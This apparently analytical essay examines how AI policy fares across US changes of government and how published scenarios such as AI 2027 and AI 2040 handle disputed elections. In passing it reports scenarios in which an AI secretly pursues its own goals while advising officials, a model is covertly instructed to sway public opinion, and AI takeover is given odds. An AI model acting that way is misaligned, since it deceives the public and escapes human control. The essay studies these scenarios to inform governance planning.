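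The approaching change of Congress imposes a deadline. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If the defence bill reached Trump in the last ten days or so of December, he could hold it until the old Congress had expired, and the new one could not override him. If the bill passed earlier, Congress could override a veto, as it did on 1 January 2021, during the disputed handover from Trump to Biden, with the defence bill that created a national AI research programme. Lobbying can also defeat a measure in any year, with or without an election. Last year Nvidia, with support from the White House, persuaded Congress to remove a similar chip measure from the defence bill.

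Other proposals are further from becoming law. In June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into statute, so that a future president could not end them by executive order on the first day in office (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill, according to a September report (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). This could help competing laboratories agree on a joint slowdown. Like the AI Kill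 Switch Act, these proposals will need new bills in January if the current Congress does not pass them.

The executive branch did not change hands and kept making policy. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts chip sales to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is an interim final rule, like Biden's chip rule of January 2025, so the next administration could undo it the same way Biden's was undone.

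Congress has already become more assertive. At a hearing on 3 December, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Lutnick signed the letters that restricted Anthropic's models in June, so Congress will have a good opportunity to examine the powers he used, if it wants to.

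Passing new laws will be harder. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that AI bills will have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. NBC News estimated that the Democrats would end up with 259 House seats, so they would need 31 Republicans there, and 13 in the Senate if they hold 54 seats. Londono welcomes this because he thinks it favours modest laws. Firm rules on AI have little chance of passing before the 2028 election unless they have wide support from both parties.

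Investors seem to have expected the vote to have some effect. Technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after it, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links the loss to the change in Congress. The vote was probably one of several causes, since Reuters reported that investors were also worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off.

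### Which policies lasted

| Policy | Legal form | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's main AI order | Executive order | Trump revoked it | First day of the new term |
| Biden's chip rule | Agency rule | Trump's officials abandoned it | 120 days after issue |
| Biden's data-centre order | Executive order | Trump revoked it | 190 days after signing |
| Instructions on agencies' use of AI | Guidance required by statute | Trump's officials replaced it | No gap |
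| TikTok ban | Statute | Trump declined to enforce it | About a year |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Statute | Took effect on schedule | No gap |
| Canada's AI bill | Unpassed bill | Lapsed with the session | No replacement in 2025 |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Voluntary promise | Continued, with changes | No gap |

Executive orders and unpassed bills were the AI policies least likely to survive a change of government. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with one signature, and a bill can lapse without a vote. Statutes lasted better because repealing one takes a new majority and usually the president's consent.

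A policy's legal form only partly explains whether it survived. Biden's older controls on selling chips to China were also agency rules, but most of them survived because Trump's officials broadly agreed with them, although Trump later allowed some sales. Legal form mainly determines how quickly a successor can end a policy. The successor must also want to end it, and with so few cases it is hard to separate the effect of legal form from that of the successor's preferences. The TikTok ban also shows that a statute depends on enforcement.

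In a contested succession, the most useful arrangement might be a regulator that can act under existing law regardless of who is president. South Korea happened to have one in its privacy commission, which could act on DeepSeek no matter who was acting president. A similarly independent American body could examine a frontier system while two claimants disputed the presidency. But the South Korean commission was dealing with a consumer app that nobody in Seoul was trying to seize. South Korea's legislature could also still pass laws by large majorities, which a divided Congress in January 2029 might be unable to do.

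The gaps would matter more if AI were advancing faster. In 2025, Trump published his plan 184 days after revoking Biden's order. The delay did little visible harm, because o3 and R1 were not powerful enough to determine who governed a country. The same delay after the next inauguration would last until 23 July 2029. If the California laboratory fully automated its research that January, the burst of progress that Davidson and colleagues consider possible could be over before the new administration published its first plan.

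## How published AI scenarios treat elections and political crises

Anyone planning for an AI advance during a disputed handover could start from published scenarios, several of which cover November 2028. For each scenario, it helps to check whether a national election takes place, whether anyone disputes the result, when the decisive AI advance comes, who controls the AI systems before and after the vote, and whether the vote changes who controls them.

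*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. In one ending the company keeps racing, and in the other it slows down. Millions of people have read the story, according to Rodriguez and Cox. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a recommendation in story form in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, recommends reading it but does not endorse the plan.

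*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, contains five scenarios with two endings each. One scenario, Plateau, spans the 2028 American election. New Consensus, an American policy group, promoted its economic programme with a short story about the 2028 campaign.

| Scenario | Is there an election? | Does anyone dispute the result? | When does the decisive advance come? | Who controls the systems? | Does the vote change that? |
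|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Yes, in November 2028 | No; the vice president wins easily | Superintelligence in April 2028 | A committee of officials and executives before the vote, a "tiny circle" afterwards | Not visibly |
| AI 2027, race ending | No mention of one | – | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | In practice the AI itself, from about the end of 2027 | – |
| AI 2040 | Yes, in November 2028 | Mowshowitz's outline goes from the campaign straight to the new policy | Superintelligence in 2040, instead of about 2030 | Companies and the president at first, then companies under international supervision | Yes, through the policy chosen in 2029 |
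| CFG, Plateau, ending A | No mention of one | – | Never; progress stalls | Many companies and users | – |
| CFG, Plateau, ending B | A "newly elected president" appears | No mention of a dispute | Reliable AI agents in 2027, but no superintelligence | Anyone with a copy of an open model | No; governments restrict open models earlier |
| New Consensus | Yes, on 7 November 2028 | No; an independent wins decisively | AI is already widespread, and its makers go bankrupt in 2028 | Private companies, then public bodies | Yes |

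### Equal help for both parties in AI 2027

AI 2027 has two endings, which are the same until October 2027. That month, a whistleblower reveals that the best system built by OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, may be working against its makers. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

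In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Every member can read the record of what any other member has asked the AI, to prevent members from using it to plot against each other.

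In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the newest model could be the world's best campaign adviser by March 2028, and the vice president is running for president. Some members of the committee that controls access to the model argue that the sitting government should be free to ask it which policies people want, because good answers would benefit the public as well as the candidate. Others point out that the same argument applies to the challengers. The committee agrees to give both major parties the same access, partly out of some members' idealism and partly out of fear that somebody would expose any favouritism. The members also expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if an unelected committee decides who wins.

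This is a believable account of how people with mixed motives might arrive at a fair rule. But it depends on members supporting different candidates, being able to see each other's requests and fearing how outsiders would react. A laboratory that had told only the White House about its model would meet none of those conditions. The rule also covers only the two major parties, so the independent who wins in the New Consensus story would have received no help.

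Access is less equal than the rule suggests, even between the two parties. In May 2028 a smaller version of the superintelligent model is released to the public with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. This helps the vice president, whose main problem is anger about AI. The government can also use the model to negotiate treaties, which the challenger cannot do even with equally good advice. In July it concludes a treaty with China that the American and Chinese AI systems negotiated, and by September the vice president, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points.

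The vice president then wins the election easily and announces a new era, and "for once, nobody doubts he is right". Kokotajlo and colleagues skip to the robots and medical cures of 2029 without describing the 74 days between the election and the inauguration or explaining who takes the president's seat on the committee. Since the winner belongs to the outgoing administration, a reader can assume that little changes.

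The challenger wanted Congress to control the AI, but the committee included several of the president's allies and few of the challenger's supporters. Any change to the AI's basic instructions needed the full committee's approval, so if the challenger had won and taken over only the president's seat, the other members could have blocked every change. Executives held between a third and two-thirds of the seats, depending on the committee's exact size, and no election could remove them.

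The treaty was also unfinished. Both countries had agreed to replace their AI chips with new ones that could run only AI systems bound by the treaty, and the agreement would be secure once a large majority of the chips on each side had been replaced. In October 2028 the new chips were still a minority. If both candidates had claimed victory in November, Chinese leaders would have had to decide whether to go on replacing their chips without knowing who would be responsible for replacing the American ones. The two countries would have had some protection, because they could replace their most important chips first, so that either would lose a lot by backing out even at an early stage.

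The easy victory is plausible, since a five-point lead would normally produce a clear result, but the size of the lead was a choice. A half-point lead would have fitted the same technical story, and the scenario would then have had to specify whose instructions the committee followed in December.

In the race ending, the company's AI secretly pursues its own goals. By December 2027 it is advising powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that month was probably the last in which people could plausibly have kept control. They describe the economy in mid-2028 and the robot factories at the end of the year, but never mention the presidential election that November. The omission makes sense within the story, because either winner would have taken advice from the same AI.

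In October 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, many legislators, especially in the opposition party, want above all to stop AI, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. That party would presumably nominate someone for president. In the race ending, growing prosperity and clever management win people over, but AI 2027 does not specify whether the nominee changes position, loses, or wins and then gives in. These would be different ways for an election to stop mattering, and the last would be the most useful to understand.

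The politics of both endings also depends heavily on the dates. If every technical event happened a year later, the model that could run a brilliant campaign would appear in February 2029, a few weeks after a new president took office, and the committee would have no election to argue about.

### AI 2040 and the presidents who come after

The election matters much more in AI 2040. The 2028 chapter is titled "AI on the Ballot", and Hamamoto (2026) writes in *What Is AI 2040?* that AI is the biggest issue of the campaign and that the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. SmarterX describes candidates backing rival plans while power concentrates in the president and a few chief executives.

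In the Plan A scenario, the US president declares in 2029 that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes a joint system of control, which China accepts. During the first year, the owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and nobody starts a new training run. Most of the world has joined by the end of that year. The scenario also sketches what happens if the United States instead sabotages China's programme (Plan B), spends part of its lead on safety (Plan C), races at nearly full speed (Plan D) or halts frontier development indefinitely (Plan S).

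Eli Lifland, a co-author, compared the plans assuming each begins in early 2029, when a disputed election would do the most damage. Hamamoto reports that Lifland put the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals at 72 per cent under Plan A and 25 per cent under Plan D. If nobody had the authority to choose a plan, the companies would probably keep racing. Suppose that Plan A has a 10 per cent chance after a settled election, and that a disputed one halves it, with Plan D taking its place. The overall chance of avoiding a takeover would then fall by 0.05 × (72 − 25), or about 2.4 percentage points. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, and the halving is hypothetical, but even a small effect on the choice of plan could matter if the estimated gap between the plans is roughly right.

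The agreement has to last until 2040, so it must survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a 20 per cent chance of producing a president who withdrew, the agreement would have a 64 per cent chance (0.8²) of surviving both. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal's collapse is the biggest danger of going too slowly. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from it within a decade or two.

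His precedents are the American and Russian treaties on nuclear weapons and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States left in 2018. Only the Iranian agreement failed because a new president abandoned it. Barack Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, so Donald Trump could withdraw on his own authority. The last of the treaties with Russia, New START, also nearly lapsed after a change of president. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, sixteen days after the inauguration that followed the disputed election of 2020, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it two days before the deadline.

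Plan A gives later presidents reasons to stay in the agreement that do not depend on their character. Hamamoto explains that China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other country could easily reach them. Each side expects to lose those computers if the agreement collapses. American adults also receive a yearly payment funded by fees on computing power and robots, starting at $45,000 in 2032. That is an election year, and a candidate who promised to abandon the agreement might be threatening voters' new income.

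These incentives would be weakest in the first few years, before the payments began and the foreign data centres grew. They also depend on each country having one government. Suppose that two people claimed the American presidency in January 2033 and one of them ordered the Chinese inspectors out. China would have to judge whether the United States had broken the agreement or whether the order came from someone without the authority to give it. If it judged wrongly, it could destroy computers that both countries wanted to keep. An agreement with such a drastic penalty needs to specify in advance who has the authority to withdraw a country from it.

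A similar difficulty arises at the end of the scenario. In Alexander's account, governments give trusted AI systems control of nuclear weapons around 2040 so that someone attempting a coup cannot launch them. The president would still make everyday decisions. To obey a president and refuse a usurper, the AI would have to distinguish between them, and in a contested succession both claimants might have credible legal arguments.

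Plan B would make a dispute over the presidency even more dangerous. It merges the workers, computers and methods of the main American laboratories into a single project under the president's ultimate control, so two claimants would be fighting over nearly all of the country's frontier AI.

The most common political objection to AI 2040 is that it needs an unusually capable president. Alexander acknowledges this, describing a "hypothetical wise statesman president" and an America that is wise "by narrative fiat", while the other countries in the story have to behave believably. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus", since private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts hear the lawsuits and the Senate must approve formal treaties.

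A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected the campaign to go differently than in the scenario, where the candidates try out "increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail". The reader thought the simplest promise would win, and that this would be a government takeover of the AI companies, noting that Americans had once banned alcohol.

Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's answer that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even if the audience probably won't listen. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, adds that the plan still works reasonably well if governments carry it out only partly or badly. The authors acknowledge that the president in their scenario is unlikely, and put the chance of anything like Plan A at between 3 and 15 per cent.

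Kokotajlo's answer is a good defence of publishing a recommendation, but it is less useful to an official who wants to know how the plan would fare under an average president who won by 8,000 votes and faces a hostile Senate. Greenblatt's answer is more useful, but even a weaker version of the plan would need somebody with undisputed authority to start it.

### Crime waves, bankruptcies and other versions of 2028

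In the second ending of CFG's Plateau scenario, an American company publishes the weights of a capable AI agent in 2027, with protections against misuse. A group of researchers breaks the protections that December. Criminals use the unrestricted versions for ransomware attacks that overwhelm retailers, transport networks and municipal governments, while disinformation destroys trust in online news. The United States, the EU and China hurriedly ban the open publication of large models. Some time between mid-2028 and mid-2029, a newly elected American president promises to stamp out AI crime.

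CFG mentions the election only in that phrase, although its scenario contains almost everything needed for a disputed one. Counties and towns run American elections. If ransomware had been shutting down local governments since the winter, some of them would probably have struggled to count or certify the vote in November. Losing candidates would then have had a plausible complaint, and the AI advance and the disputed succession would have had a common cause.

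The New Consensus story reverses the usual relationship between AI and power. In 2028, free AI models turn out to be as good in practice as the expensive ones. The large AI companies cannot repay what they borrowed to build data centres, and they go bankrupt along with banks. Kate Park, an engineer laid off by General Motors, runs as an independent and wins in a landslide. In the first week of the handover, she announces that the bankrupt companies' models and computers will become public services.

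But Park's predecessor would still run the government for about the next ten weeks, while the companies' creditors would be trying to sell whatever they could. The outgoing president does not appear in the story. In reality, a bankruptcy judge would have to approve the sale of a failed company's main assets, including its model weights. Courts of appeals appoint bankruptcy judges for fourteen-year terms, so a judge's authority would not depend on who won the election. Bankruptcy might therefore provide a neutral custodian that a healthy company lacks, though a judge whose job is to repay creditors may prefer the highest bidder to the safest one.

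Park's landslide also avoids the most likely problem with a strong independent candidate, which is that three candidates split the electoral votes and nobody gets a majority. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president. Nearly every member would have belonged to a party Park was running against, so she could have come first by a wide margin and still lost. The ownership of several AI companies would have depended on the result.

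Planners tend to leave out domestic politics when they choose the variables for their frameworks. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* builds eight possible futures from three yes-or-no questions: whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be hard to copy, and whether China is really racing for the lead. In all eight, the United States is a single actor that can choose a strategy. CFG presents its five scenarios in terms of how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates it, though its full framework has more factors.

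Scenario writers also learn from one another. CFG consulted its own panel of experts and gathered informal comments from other scenario projects, including the one behind AI 2027. This probably improves the technical detail, but it also makes the smooth elections in several scenarios weaker evidence of a considered judgement than if the writers had worked separately.

### Why writers leave disputes out

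Writers seldom explain why they left something out, so most of the evidence here comes from remarks about other omissions.

The simplest reason for leaving out a disputed election is length. In a forum discussion of AI 2040, an AI Futures Project author said that the alternatives to Plan A got less detail than the main story and deliberately ended ambiguously. A realistic disputed succession would need governors, judges, two houses of Congress and several deadlines, which would add a lot to a story about AI. This is a fair reason for not telling the whole dispute. But AI 2040 runs to 90 pages and specifies which country would host whose data centres, so it had room for a sentence saying that the loser conceded promptly.

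Writers may also fear seeming partisan. The same AI Futures Project author was reluctant to discuss enhancing human intelligence, partly because it would "raise a lot of hackles", though the author also thought it less important than some readers did. Alexander says the team moved its ideas about auctioning galaxies out of the main text for fear of alienating policymakers in Washington. Mowshowitz warns that playing down the race with China would risk politicising the scenario. These remarks show that writers and their supporters think about which readers a passage might put off, though none of the remarks is about elections.

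JD Vance may be on the ballot in 2028, so a story in which "the vice president" refuses to concede would look like an accusation against him. The Transition Integrity Project's 2020 exercises drew a similar complaint. Leaving the parties unnamed helps a little, but it would be better to publish two versions in which the parties swap roles, so that readers on each side see their own candidate behave badly once. That takes some extra work, and a few readers would still quote only the version they liked.

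The most defensible reason to leave a political crisis out of a scenario is to isolate technical causes. The endings of AI 2027 diverge at one vote about an AI system, so readers can trace the effects of that decision. If the story also included a stolen election, readers could not tell whether the technology or the politics had caused a disaster.

This justifies holding politics constant, but not leaving the assumption unstated. A smooth handover is an assumption, just like a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not really hold politics constant, since the treaty with China moves the polls and probably decides the election. Mowshowitz notes that the AI 2040 team published a supplement separating the hopeful parts of its scenario from the realistic ones. Including "every election produces an undisputed winner" in a supplement like this would remove most of the objection.

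Some writers may believe that elections will not matter once AI is powerful enough, as the race ending implies. If so, their scenarios need more political detail about the period before that point, because it includes the last election that could affect the outcome.

### Ways of including a disputed succession

A *branch* suits an existing story. For example, the slowdown ending could split on election night in November 2028. In the new version, the vice president leads by a few thousand votes in two states, the challenger refuses to concede, and the committee has to decide whether both sides keep their access to the AI until January. Because everything earlier stays the same, readers can attribute the differences to the dispute. However, a branch examines only one moment, so it doesn't cover a dispute that begins before the model exists, and each further branch needs its own ending.

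Treating the political situation as a *separate axis* suits planners who want to cover many futures briefly. CFG used morphological analysis, which resembles the way GO-Science combined its variables. The two headline variables in CFG's scenarios produce four combinations, and adding a third with the values "settled government", "result disputed until Congress decides" and "no agreed president at noon on 20 January" would produce twelve. Planners could discard combinations that add nothing, such as a three-week lawsuit in a world where AI progress has stopped.

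With an axis, scenario writers can't forget the question, because every scenario needs a value. But an axis treats a dispute as a background condition, like slow economic growth. A contested succession changes from day to day, and whether an AI advance comes before or after the electors vote may matter more than whether there is a dispute at all. The axis would also look independent of the others, though it may not be, as the ransomware in CFG's scenario illustrates.

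A *surprise event* suits exercises for people who will have to act. Referees can announce halfway through that both candidates have claimed victory, or that a laboratory has automated its research, and then watch what the players do. Wargames about AI are already common enough to build on. According to Manuel, AI 2027 says that wargames informed its scenario. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams act as governments and technology companies over several simulated years. A game like that could include an election as an event that one team does not control.

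Exercises are expensive, and their results depend on who plays, but they can reveal things that a writer working alone would miss because the writer knows what every character knows. A player acting as a Commerce Department official may spend all of December unaware that the laboratory has discovered anything. An exercise is probably the best of these methods for a laboratory or agency that needs a procedure before 2028. A branch would reach far more readers, and an axis is the easiest way to check that a set of scenarios covers the subject.

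### A possible exercise

The following exercise would take two days and use the California laboratory as its setting. It has eight teams of three or four people:

- the laboratory's managers
- its engineers and security staff
- the outgoing White House
- the first claimant
- the second claimant
- officials from the Commerce Department and the NSA
- congressional leaders
- Chinese negotiators

The game starts with both candidates claiming victory. They have invented names and no parties. The engineers form their own team because they can refuse an order that the managers accept. Referees play the courts, the press and a competing laboratory.

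| Date in the game | What the referees reveal | Who learns it | Decision to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2028 | An unreleased model can do the work of the laboratory's best researchers | The laboratory | Whom the managers tell, and how long they wait |
| 15 December | The president asks the laboratory to let the NSA test the model | The laboratory, the White House and the NSA | Whether the laboratory agrees, and whether anyone tells the claimants |
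| 19 December | The electors tie at 269 each, and a newspaper publishes the test results | Everyone | How willing each claimant is to concede, before and after reading the article |
| 6 January 2029 | The House deadlocks, 34 senators stay away, and China offers a joint pause in training | Everyone, except that only the White House hears of the offer | Who answers China, and what they promise on behalf of the next president |
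| 20 January, noon | The Speaker and the secretary of state both take the oath and send the laboratory conflicting orders | Everyone | Which order each person follows, and whether anyone could later undo the result |

At each step, before any discussion, the players privately write down their decisions, who they think has the authority to give the order, which law the order relies on and what would change their minds. Privacy matters because a confident colleague can make a divided team look united. On 20 January, for example, the engineers may turn out to have been planning to disobey the managers.

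Playing this game with only one group could not separate the effect of the AI advance from the effect of the dispute. A second group should therefore play with the same dispute but no new model, and a third with the same model but a clear winner. Comparing the first two groups would show whether news of the advance made the claimants less willing to concede. Comparing the first and third would show which of the laboratory's difficulties came from the dispute and which would have arisen in any handover. Three groups would need at least 72 players.

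Three games are far too few to estimate a probability. The players would also know that they faced no prison sentence for disobeying an order and would gain no real power by winning, so their willingness to concede might be a poor guide to a real candidate's. The games would be more reliable for finding gaps in procedure. If the managers in all three groups spend an hour trying to work out which official to call on a Saturday, the real laboratory can settle that question the following week. A scenario writer could also base a branch on the players' notes, which would record the motives and mistakes of people who did not know how the story would end.
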